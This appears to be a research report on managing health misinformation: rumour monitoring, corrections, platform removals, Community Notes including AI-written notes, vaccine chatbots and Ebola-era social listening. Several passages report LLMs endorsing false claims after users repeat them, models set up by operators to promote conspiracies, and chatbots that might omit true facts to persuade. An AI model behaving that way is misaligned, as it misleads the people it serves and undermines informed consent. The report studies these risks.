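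*Establishing Infodemic Management in Germany* describes a weekly version of this process planned by the Robert Koch Institute, the country's national public health institute. The institute's team considered 42 data sources and kept 16, including emails from the public, questions at press conferences and requests from members of parliament. Each analyst would extract themes from one or more sources. The team would then rate each theme by how much it could discourage healthy behaviour and how often it appeared compared with earlier reports. The institute's president would have to approve the report before it was sent out.

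Clearance can take up much of the time available. During an emergency, WHO and UNICEF want reports to use data no more than two weeks old, so a report on the past week's posts leaves about a week for clearance. If a separate report would take too long, the German framework suggests adding a few indicators to the regular situation report. The institute would start the process only for major or unusual outbreaks. The paper describes a plan and doesn't evaluate any actual reports.

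Some monitoring does not lead to a recommendation. In White and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 71% of those who answered made recommendations based on their analysis. Of the 33 who didn't, 15 said recommendations weren't required and 11 said they lacked the time. Most respondents spent a quarter or less of their working hours on social media analysis.

### Choosing a response

The response doesn't have to be a message. These examples are adapted from the manual:

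| What analysts find | Possible response |
|---|---|
| People can't get the rapid tests they are supposed to use before travelling | Fix the supply, and explain what to do without a test |
| Families say older relatives can't get to a vaccination site | Send mobile vaccination teams |
| Three ministries publish conflicting travel rules | Agree on one set of rules |
| A film attacking vaccine safety passes a million views | Help fact-checkers, and make accurate pages easier to find |

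Only the film involves a false claim. In the other cases people are describing real problems, so even a perfectly accurate misinformation detector would not flag them. WHO and UNICEF warn analysts against recommending more communication by default, since more messaging won't help a community that is angry about how health workers treat it.

For low-risk narratives, the manual recommends little or no response. One argument for staying silent is that a rebuttal usually has to mention the rumour, which can introduce it to people who hadn't heard it. As an invented example, suppose 500,000 people see a rebuttal that reassures one in 100 of those who already knew the rumour and worries one in 1,000 of those who didn't. If 2% of the audience knew the rumour, the rebuttal reassures 100 people and worries 490. If 20% knew it, the rebuttal reassures 1,000 and worries 400. At these rates, it reassures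 more people than it worries once more than about 9% of the audience has heard the rumour.

The risk that corrections spread false claims to new audiences may be smaller than it seems. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) ran three experiments with 1,718 participants, some of whom read corrections of claims they had never encountered. A week later, these participants did not hold stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

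That result covers only the effect on readers' beliefs. A rebuttal can also lead journalists to cover a rumour or send people to the account that started it. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that public corrections can bring likes and followers to the accounts they correct. An agency can reduce these risks by responding only where the rumour is circulating, for example by briefing midwives in one district instead of holding a national press conference.

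### Corrections, prebunking and better services

Corrections generally make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Evaluating the Impact of Attempts to Correct Health Misinformation on Social Media*, Walter, Brooks and colleagues (2021) combined the results of 24 experiments, which had 6,086 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, which means the typical person who saw a correction would have more accurate beliefs than about 66% of people who didn't.

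Behaviour is harder to change than belief. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) tested several messages on 1,759 American parents. Information refuting a link between the measles vaccine and autism reduced belief in the link. But among parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, it also reduced their stated intention to vaccinate a future child. The correction may have prompted them to think of other objections.

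Prebunking can begin before a particular rumour appears. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) used YouTube advertisements to show people short videos about manipulation techniques, such as emotional language. In a field test with 22,632 users, those who had seen a video were about five percentage points more likely to identify the technique when asked within a day. The gain was small, but such advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply. The test didn't measure whether the videos changed anyone's health decisions.

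Monitoring could help agencies choose more specific claims to prebunk. According to WHO and UNICEF, the rumour that vaccines cause infertility has circulated about vaccines for polio, Ebola, COVID-19, measles, HPV and flu, so an agency introducing a new vaccine can prepare for it before the first post appears.

Better services can have much larger effects. *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomised trial in villages in Rajasthan. In villages without the programme, 6% of young children were fully immunised. The rate was 18% in villages with reliable monthly vaccination camps, and 39% where the camps also gave parents lentils and metal plates. Coverage started very low and local clinics were unreliable, so a country with good services would gain less. Even so, an agency that blames every missed vaccination on misinformation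 may overlook the most effective remedy.

### Removing posts and accounts

Platforms can delete false claims and the accounts that repeat them. Facebook announced in December 2020 that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to vaccines in general. *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) covers 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. It uses a year of earlier data to forecast activity without the policy, then compares the forecasts with actual activity up to February 2022.

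| | Posts compared with forecast | Engagement compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | −51% | −27% (−72% to +90%) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | −68% | +33% (+5% to +69%) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −28% | −22% (−31% to −12%) |
| Pro-vaccine groups | +15% (−8% to +45%) | +9% (−3% to +23%) |

The number of anti-vaccine posts fell sharply, but engagement with them (likes, comments, shares and other reactions) did not clearly fall. The remaining material also got worse in some ways. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds that a post was about severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 41% higher than forecast. By the end of the study, 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages were gone.

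Broniatowski and colleagues blame Facebook's structure, which lets users who lose one source easily find another. Someone who runs a page can also run groups, whose members can repost what Facebook deletes, and posts with many reactions rise in other people's news feeds. Links to less moderated platforms such as Rumble, BitChute and Gab roughly tripled.

The study's results don't rule out that removal worked. For anti-vaccine pages, the range includes a 72% drop in engagement. The policy also began just as the first COVID-19 vaccines became available, when interest in vaccines would have surged anyway. Comparing anti-vaccine with pro-vaccine groups corrects for this only if the surge affected both equally, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Engagement also doesn't measure views.

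Results from Twitter were similarly discouraging. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets. Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020 and added a "five strikes" rule for repeat offenders in March 2021. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics then produced a smaller share of tweets than forecast. But the share from all vaccine-sceptical communities rose from about 25% before the policies to about 60% by the end of 2022, and their retweets per follower rose about 2.5 times. The researchers do not claim that the policies caused the increase, because the vaccine rollout and the attack on the US Capitol happened at about the same time. They also cite a study that found misinformation fell after Twitter suddenly removed 70,000 accounts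 in January 2021.

### The move from removal to notes

Platforms have since dropped many of these rules, amid disputes over government pressure. Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on COVID-19 misinformation on 23 November 2022. YouTube retired the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024 but kept a general policy on medical misinformation. In September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, said creators banned under the old COVID-19 rules would get a chance to return. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and introduced user-written notes modelled on X's Community Notes.

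Meta's change affects how far flagged posts spread, as well as who writes the corrections. Facebook used to limit the spread of posts that fact-checkers had flagged, but neither Meta nor X automatically reduces the reach of a post with a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*. A note therefore has to work by persuading the people who read it.

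On X, volunteers propose notes and rate one another's. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who have usually disagreed with each other find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political camp to control the notes, but an accurate note about vaccines may never appear if one camp rejects it.

Community Notes on X about COVID-19 vaccination are usually accurate. In a 2024 research letter in *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97% of a random sample of 205 such notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). About half cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies. The corrected posts averaged more than a million views each, Medical Xpress (2024) reports. Allen and colleagues did not measure how many false posts went without a note, or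 whether the notes changed anyone's mind.

Notes also reduce sharing. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) matched posts that received a visible note with similar posts that didn't. After the note appeared, reposts fell by an average of 62% more than for the matched posts over the same hours. The posts covered all subjects, so the effect on vaccine claims could differ.

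Most notes appear too late to make much difference. The median note became visible 18.1 hours after the post, while posts with notes typically got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. If the number of reposts still to come keeps halving every 6.25 hours, only 13% remain after 18.1 hours. A note that appears then and cuts the remaining reposts by 62% prevents about 8% of all reposts. If the same note appeared after two hours, it would prevent about 50%.

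Many notes never appear. For *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 48,295 English notes on health posts up to October 2025. Contributors had rated 10.1% of them helpful and 3.0% unhelpful, and the rest had no verdict.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes, but people still decide which ones appear. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own system on X for three months. It searched for evidence, decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote one. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, and they also did better on health posts.

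Only 13% of the AI notes on X became visible, compared with 18% of the human ones. X sent posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

X has since built a much larger system, an AI writer that predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note, researches and drafts one, and discards drafts that raters would probably reject. It deletes a note if early ratings are poor. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this one writer produced 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. The daily number of visible notes from all writers, human and AI, rose by 86% in about a year.

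These figures come from the people who run Community Notes, and they measure what raters found helpful, not how many AI notes on vaccines are accurate. The 97% from the *JAMA* letter therefore may not apply to AI notes. A system trained to please raters might also avoid claims on which an accurate note would divide them. But for 42% of the posts with a helpful note, no human proposed one, so many of those posts might otherwise have gone uncorrected.

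Once notes can be drafted quickly, the main delay is rating them. Fu and colleagues' system drafts a health note in under two minutes, but *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 7.2 hours for a verdict among health notes that received one. On the same assumptions as before, a note that appeared 7.2 hours after the post would prevent about 28% of reposts, compared with 8%, but most of the spread would still happen before the note appeared.

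### Whether monitoring improves health

It remains unclear whether automated monitoring has improved any health outcome. An agency could detect a rumour quickly and answer it well without preventing any illness. The evaluation of WHO's EARS platform tested how well it sorted posts, and the German framework had yet to produce a report. *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, a review of the research, notes that neither of two detection studies it examined recorded what happened after the program found misinformation.

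Few published reports describe the use of AI in public health practice more generally. For a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Harrison (2026) screened 5,400 records and found only eight reports of public health professionals using AI tools in practice. Three were about chatbots, two about symptom checkers, two about summarising research and one about forecasting demand for services. Most of the reports did not robustly evaluate whether the tools worked. The review excluded outbreaks and covered only settings relevant to high-income countries, so it can't show how much evidence exists on monitoring rumours in an epidemic.

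A large trial during the pandemic shows that researchers can measure how online messages affect health. For *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections*, Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) randomly chose areas of the United States where Facebook users would see videos of doctors and nurses asking people to stay home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. Recorded infections after the holidays were 3.5% lower in the chosen areas (range 0.7% to 6.2%). The campaign didn't depend on monitoring rumours, so the result is evidence for the messages but not for the monitoring.

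A similar trial could test monitoring by giving health teams in randomly chosen districts weekly insights from automated monitoring, while teams elsewhere rely on hotlines and field reports. Both groups would need the same budget for responding, or the trial would also measure the effect of extra money. Researchers would compare vaccination records between the two groups. The trial would need many districts, because rumours and corrections would spread between them and make any difference harder to detect. The teams would also have to agree to the trial before an outbreak began.

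## Chatbots that answer questions and correct false beliefs

Press statements and Community Notes give every reader the same text, but a chatbot can answer one parent's question, such as whether a daughter with asthma can have the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of almost all cervical cancer. Health agencies were using chatbots in the first months of COVID-19, but most could only send prewritten replies. LLMs compose new replies, which makes them more useful but much harder to check.

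### From menus to language models

WHO launched a typical early chatbot on WhatsApp in March 2020. Users typed "hi", picked a numbered topic from a menu and received a text that WHO had written. A scripted bot like this won't invent a side effect, but it can't answer questions outside its menu. *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, a 2023 review, found only six vaccine chatbots. In two of them, a person secretly stood in for the software, and only one of the other four could compose its own replies.

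An LLM can respond to almost any question, but its training data may be out of date. Morita, Lotto and colleagues (2024), in *What is the impact of artificial intelligence-based chatbots on infodemic management?*, give the example of a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021. Someone who asked it about the new COVID-19 booster in April 2023 would have been told that it had no information about any boosters. Retrieval, which improved LLM fact-checking, also helps here because it lets the model use the agency's current guidance.

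### How a health chatbot answers a question

Suppose a parent asks a health agency's chatbot, "My daughter is 13 and has asthma. Is the HPV jab safe for her?" The chatbot searches the agency's approved guidance, which has already been divided into short passages, for the most relevant ones. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on 687 British government documents split into 5,358 passages.

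Their best systems searched twice, once by meaning, using embeddings, and once by keywords. They then merged the two rankings with this formula:

score = α ÷ (60 + rank by meaning) + (1 − α) ÷ (60 + rank by keywords)

The weight α sets how much the search by meaning counts, and 0.75 worked best for the strongest embedding model. Suppose a general passage on HPV vaccine safety ranks first by meaning and fifth by keywords, while a passage on asthma and vaccines ranks second by meaning and first by keywords. The general passage scores 0.75 ÷ 61 + 0.25 ÷ 65 = 0.01614, and the asthma passage scores 0.75 ÷ 62 + 0.25 ÷ 61 = 0.01620, so the asthma passage ranks higher. Merging the rankings improved the results for all eight embedding models. With the strongest model, the right passage ranked first 80% of the time and in the top five 97% of the time.

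The LLM then receives the question and the top few passages and drafts a reply. If the advice changes, the agency can replace the document without retraining the model.

A chatbot can run safety checks before and after an LLM drafts a reply. If a user reports trouble breathing after an injection, the chatbot should send a fixed emergency instruction without waiting for the LLM. A second program can compare the LLM's draft with the retrieved passages and block it if it contains advice that the passages don't support. When the search finds nothing relevant, the safest reply says that the guidance doesn't cover the question and gives a nurse's telephone number.

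Referring chatbot users to a person works only if staff are available to answer them. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scripted chatbot for South Asian adults that let users contact trained research assistants on demand. An agency that offers this to a whole country during an outbreak would need a call centre.

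### Accuracy with and without the guidance

Feldman and colleagues used 7,929 multiple-choice questions that an LLM had written from the British guidance. The table shows some of the results, including two from a 2025 test on the same questions.

| Who answered | Guidance retrieved? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People allowed a brief web search | No | 88% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 92.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B (1 billion parameters) | Yes | 66.4% |
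| Gemma-3-4B (4 billion) | Yes | 95.6% |
| Phi-4-14B (14 billion) | Yes | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion) | Yes | 99.5% |

A model small enough to run on an agency's own computers did better with retrieval than a much larger model did without it. Llama's score may be too high because Llama also wrote the questions, but several other models scored close to 99%.

These scores are higher than an agency should expect in practice. Every question had an answer in the guidance, so the test couldn't show whether a model would answer anyway when the guidance didn't cover a question. Multiple-choice options also give hints. Feldman and colleagues cite a study in which LLMs beat chance when given only the answer options. In the 2025 test, no model scored above 75% when it had to write its own answer.

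Feldman and colleagues therefore also had models with retrieval write open answers, and used another LLM to grade them. Most of the medium and large models included the key points about 90% of the time, but even the best model kept strictly to the relevant passage in only 64% of its answers. Its other answers added material that might have been sound advice from elsewhere in the guidance or might have been unsupported.

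The grader's agreement with two human reviewers on factual accuracy was close to chance, and the reviewers agreed only moderately with each other. The share of open answers that contain a factual mistake is therefore still uncertain, and this is what an agency most needs to know before launching a chatbot.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Changing the mind of someone who already believes a false claim is a different task from answering a question accurately. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

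Belief fell about 20% among people who discussed their theory, and in the first of the two experiments it had not recovered two months later. Among people whose theory was about COVID-19, belief fell 11.8 points more than in the control group (range 7.0 to 16.6) on a scale from 0 to 100. But most participants still leaned towards their theory. In the first experiment, 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale.

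In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analysis instead of 2,190. The fall of about 20% remained, but the COVID-19 and 27% figures predate the correction. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports reproducing the results with students in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. That is more reassuring than the reanalysis.

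Health agencies would most like to reach people before they come to believe a conspiracy theory. Uko (2026) recalls in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that the story that 5G masts spread the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in 2020. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment run soon after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024, when few facts were available. Five rounds of conversation with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attempt by 0.38 standard deviations, so a typical participant ended up less convinced than about 65% of the control group. The model partly achieved this by encouraging caution about early reports, which would also suit the first days of an outbreak. However, the control group combined people who read a fact sheet with people who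 chatted about something irrelevant, so the result doesn't show how much better a chatbot works than a fact sheet.

### Trials on vaccination

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, compared chatbot conversations with government health material. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who weren't sure. Some parents saw nothing, some read their own government's HPV material for at least three minutes, and the others talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, which replied either in its usual style or with short, chatty messages.

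| | Effect on intention straight afterwards | Effect after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 standard deviations | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | None detected |
| Chatbot, chatty style | 0.33 | None detected |

None of the other groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who saw nothing. The trial could have missed a small effect, because it recruited fewer people than planned and 45 days may be too short to arrange a vaccination. About 81% of parents in the chatbot groups answered the main question, compared with 87% of those who received the government material, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Even so, the trial does not support replacing a good leaflet with a chatbot.

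*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a trial in China. The trial randomly assigned 180 school classes to either two weeks' access to an LLM chatbot or whatever local promotion already existed. Of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 parents in the other group. Most of these were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group received a dose within the two weeks, or about one extra vaccination for every 80 families offered the chatbot. Some of the bookings will have led to vaccinations later.

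The chatbot may have worked by helping willing parents with practical matters, such as which vaccine to choose and where to get it. Nearly three-quarters of parents were willing at the start, in a country where most families pay for the vaccine themselves and few girls have had it. In the chatbot group, 49% of parents consulted a health professional about the vaccine, against 18% in the comparison group. The chatbot doesn't seem to have worked by persuading reluctant parents, since willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The comparison group received no new material, so a leaflet with a booking link might have done as well.

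*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, a 2025 trial in Hong Kong with 374 participants aged 65 or over, tested a mostly scripted chatbot that used AI to answer questions. Its users had sessions at the start and after one, two and three months, and significantly more of them got vaccinated than in a group whose chatbot sent standard information and couldn't answer questions. The scripted messages were also tailored to each user, so the AI answers may not explain the difference. *Stakeholder Experiences With the Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Chatbot* cites a trial in Argentina in which a WhatsApp chatbot nearly doubled COVID-19 vaccination compared with one-way reminders.

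Trials published in 2026 don't appear to have measured whether participants got vaccinated. The best evidence that chatbots can increase vaccination therefore comes from older systems that were linked to a vaccination service and that users could return to.

### How persuasive current models are

The vaccine trials used old models, and newer ones can be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, which were about British policy issues, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times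 as effective as canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

Speed explains much of the models' advantage over human debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and length, it only matched the debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved.

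This may explain why GPT-4o did no better than government material on HPV, since a leaflet, unlike a person typing, can match an LLM's supply of facts. The British, American and Canadian leaflets were 589 to 680 words long, and the chatbot in its usual style wrote about 820.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. An agency that wanted to influence whether people get a seasonal vaccine would have to time the conversation well or repeat it. Participants had also been paid to talk for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long on a ministry's website.

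### What can go wrong

Even a chatbot with a small error rate gives many wrong answers if enough people use it. At the 98% accuracy of the best chatbot in Siebielec and Raciborski's vaccine test, a service that handled a million questions would give 20,000 wrong answers, in the same assured tone as the right ones. Users may not notice the errors. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was wrong. The chatty version in the HPV trial was no more persuasive than the usual one, so an agency would probably lose little by choosing a plainer style.

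A chatbot may also begin to endorse a false claim if the user keeps repeating it. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports that researchers repeated the same false statement to seven LLMs throughout a conversation, and the models endorsed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. That range is wide enough to justify testing models this way before an agency chooses one, since single-question tests would miss the problem.

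Retrieval reduces the risk of outdated advice but doesn't remove it. If a ministry changes its booster policy on Monday but doesn't update the chatbot's documents until Friday, the chatbot will give the old advice until then and cite an official source for it. The chatbot may continue to do so after Friday if the old document stays in the collection.

Chatbots would serve some people worse than others. In the multilingual test of vaccine knowledge, LLMs gave over 40% more wrong answers in Chinese than in English. They may do even worse in languages with far less written text to learn from. For those languages, an agency might do better to use a scripted bot, with nurses translating the answers to the 50 most common questions. Unreliable internet is also an obstacle for health workers in India, who asked in *Stakeholder Experiences* for a vaccine chatbot that worked offline.

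A chatbot's operator can also set it up to mislead. Researchers have shown that LLMs can follow instructions to give false health advice. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated models that promoted a theory as more informative than those that argued against one.

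The same experiments also had more hopeful results. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 nearly always refused to promote them. When a model did promote them, a later correction reversed the effect. But the accuracy instruction helps only if the operator includes it, and someone running a fake health service would leave it out or pick a model that doesn't refuse.

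### Whether a public body should persuade citizens this way

In the HPV trial, the researchers instructed the chatbot to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. A health ministry could do the same with a much more persuasive model and invite every parent in the country to talk to it.

One argument for governments using chatbots in this way is that they already try to persuade people about health through posters and television advertisements, and few people object when a nurse persuades a hesitant parent. Refusing a measles vaccine also endangers babies who are too young to have one, so the state has a stronger claim to intervene than it would over a purely private choice. If it holds back, supplement sellers and anti-vaccine campaigners will still try to persuade people, and they can use the same models. The method also doesn't depend on deceit. Costello,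 Pennycook and Rand told participants that they were talking to an AI, and it still changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasion built on large amounts of information could leave citizens better informed, if the information is accurate and people can absorb it.

The main objection also rests on that condition. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when the chatbot was making things up. So a parent's change of mind is poor evidence that the parent heard good reasons. Doctors and journalists can't check a million different private conversations the way they can check a poster.

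Official advice can also be wrong. In March 2020, a chatbot that followed WHO's guidance would have argued people out of the correct belief that COVID-19 was airborne, and a more persuasive chatbot would have done more damage. This problem is harder in the first weeks of an outbreak, when the evidence is least settled and governments have the strongest reason to persuade people.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could strengthen already powerful states and large companies, and that the firms that build the models could influence debates by deciding what their models argue for. A ministry that rents a model gives its supplier some say over what citizens hear. Governments also sometimes use such influence dishonestly, as the US military did in its secret campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines.

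Much of the disagreement is about the goal the agency gives the chatbot. A chatbot instructed to answer accurately, and to mention rare side effects when they are relevant, may persuade many people because the evidence favours the vaccine. One instructed to raise the vaccination rate may leave out a true but discouraging fact that a parent needs for informed consent. An agency could publish its instructions, label the chatbot as AI, keep its use voluntary and let outside reviewers read a sample of conversations with names removed. It would also have to accept that some well-informed parents will still say no. These measures wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the state should never use such a persuasive tool on its citizens, but they would make it harder for a ministry to start pressuring parents unnoticed.

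On present evidence, agencies would also gain little from the more contentious kind of chatbot. The chatbot that tried to persuade parents did no better than a leaflet. The one in China increased bookings but did not make parents measurably more willing. A ministry could probably get most of that increase in bookings from a chatbot that answers questions and helps people make an appointment.

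## How monitoring worked in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

When Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in May 2026, WHO no longer had EARS, and most of the online discussion came from Kinshasa, more than 1,700 km from the epicentre. WHO heard about a deadly illness in Mongbwalu, in Ituri province, on 5 May. Laboratory tests confirmed the Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola, on 15 May, according to *Ebola Business* (Insecurity Insight, 2026). *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (Kabumba and Adetayo, 2026) reports that the virus had already been spreading unnoticed for weeks. It has no licensed vaccine or specific treatment, so control depends on people reporting symptoms, naming their contacts and accepting safe burials.

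By 2 December there had been 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Cases had more than doubled since 26 August, when WHO reported 5,794.

Violence has slowed the response throughout the outbreak. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, counted 31 security incidents involving health workers and facilities in the first six months: four armed attacks, 16 assaults on responders, and 11 cases in which people burned or targeted a facility (Xinhua, *Africa CDC warns attacks on health workers hamper Ebola response*, 2026). Rumours don't explain all of the violence. In early November, attackers killed 66 civilians in one part of North Kivu, including three health workers, and responders lost track of more than 1,000 people who had been in contact with Ebola patients.

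### Who listened, and what they automated

WHO's EIOS system (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) automatically scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio for signs of unusual illness. Etien Luc Koua of WHO's African office says in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that 44 of the region's 47 countries use EIOS and that Congo uses it daily. The system looks for signals such as reports of unexplained deaths in a village, but not ordinarily for posts claiming that doctors invented those deaths.

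The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance (AIRA), a network run by WHO's African office, tracks rumours and summarised the main ones every two weeks. WHO AFRO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026) had already recorded talk of "Ebola business", the idea that people were exaggerating the outbreak to attract money. In the summaries, AIRA gives no counts and doesn't explain how it gathered or sorted the conversations.

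The most detailed figures come from Insecurity Insight, a Swiss humanitarian research group whose six briefings cover 14 May to 22 June. The group collected public posts about Ebola on X and Facebook from accounts with an internet address in Congo, along with the comments under the busiest posts. Its last two briefings also used clips from Rootwise, a radio-monitoring service. Mercy Corps' *DRC Ebola Outbreak* describes how the aid organisation's field teams tracked rumours through religious leaders, women's and youth groups, teachers and motorbike associations.

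| Who listened | What they followed | Steps done by software | Steps done by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIOS | Signs of disease in news, social media and some radio | Scanning | Investigating the signals |
| AIRA | Public concerns and rumours | Not published | Not published |
| Insecurity Insight | Public posts and comments | Keyword estimate of harmful comments | Reading posts and comments, describing narratives |
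| Rootwise | Six radio stations | Digital capture; sorting method not published | Comparison with online comments, by Insecurity Insight |
| Mercy Corps | Conversations in affected communities | None described | Listening, recording and analysis |

The most automated system wasn't used to find false claims, and people did most of the published work on them. Insecurity Insight doesn't mention a trained classifier or an LLM in its briefings.

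More software might have helped with the volume of posts, but not with rumours that never reached the internet. *The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak in the DRC* (Nehring and Sittig, 2026) describes an analysis of about 30,000 posts on X, in which health authorities and established media dominated the discussion in May. It also quotes a Congolese fact-checker, Ange Adihe Kasongo, who says that rural misinformation starts in conversation and reaches social media later. Nehring and Sittig recommend software for monitoring online discussion, and telephone, radio or direct conversations where news spreads mostly by word of mouth.

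### How many comments were harmful?

Insecurity Insight's *What Evidence That These Statistics Are Not Lies?* (2026) compares all six periods. In it, "harmful" covers denial of the epidemic, "Ebola business", hate speech, bioweapon claims and conspiracy theories about aid.

| Period | Posts | Comments analysed | Harmful share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 May | 819 | 1,246 | about 6% |
| 18–24 May | 2,607 | 1,724 | about 3% |
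| 25 May–1 June | 3,166 | 3,890 | about 4% |
| 2–8 June | 1,608 | 3,235 | about 3% |
| 9–15 June | 1,775 | 3,282 | about 5% |
| 15–22 June | 1,547 | 4,382 | about 2% |

The analysts read all the comments but didn't have time to code each one formally, so the percentages come from a keyword search. Insecurity Insight calls these figures "an approximate floor" because a keyword search misses sarcasm and implication.

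The true share may have been several times higher. The first briefing had put the harmful share of the same 1,246 comments at about 35%, presumably from the analysts' own reading. That is about 436 comments, while the keyword search found about 75. If both figures use the same definition of "harmful", the search found at most 17% of the harmful comments. At that rate, the 2% in the last period would correspond to about 12%. But the rate probably changed from week to week, so even the direction of the trend is uncertain. The keywords may also have flagged harmless comments, such as ones that mocked the idea of "Ebola business".

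The share of comments containing harmful narratives also varied widely by type of post. Insecurity Insight's *Ebola, a Disease Created by White People* (2026), which covers 9–15 June, found a harmful narrative in roughly 30% of comments under posts announcing funding or case figures. The share was under 4% in discussions of the US travel ban on Congolese travellers and close to zero under posts about constitutional reform. This breakdown is more useful to a health agency than the overall percentage because the agency writes some of those announcements itself. Insecurity Insight suggests stating what the money is meant to achieve, not only the amount.

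### The football surge

Comments rose by 33% in the week of 15–22 June, and most of the increase was about football and politics. It could easily have been mistaken for growing alarm about Ebola. Congo's men's team was at the World Cup, and the opposition politician Martin Fayulu said that nobody should use its success to hide the government's failures. His statement drew 1,160 comments, more than the week's total increase of 1,100. The five busiest posts accounted for 53% of all comments, and only a small share of comments in the political discussions mentioned the epidemic.

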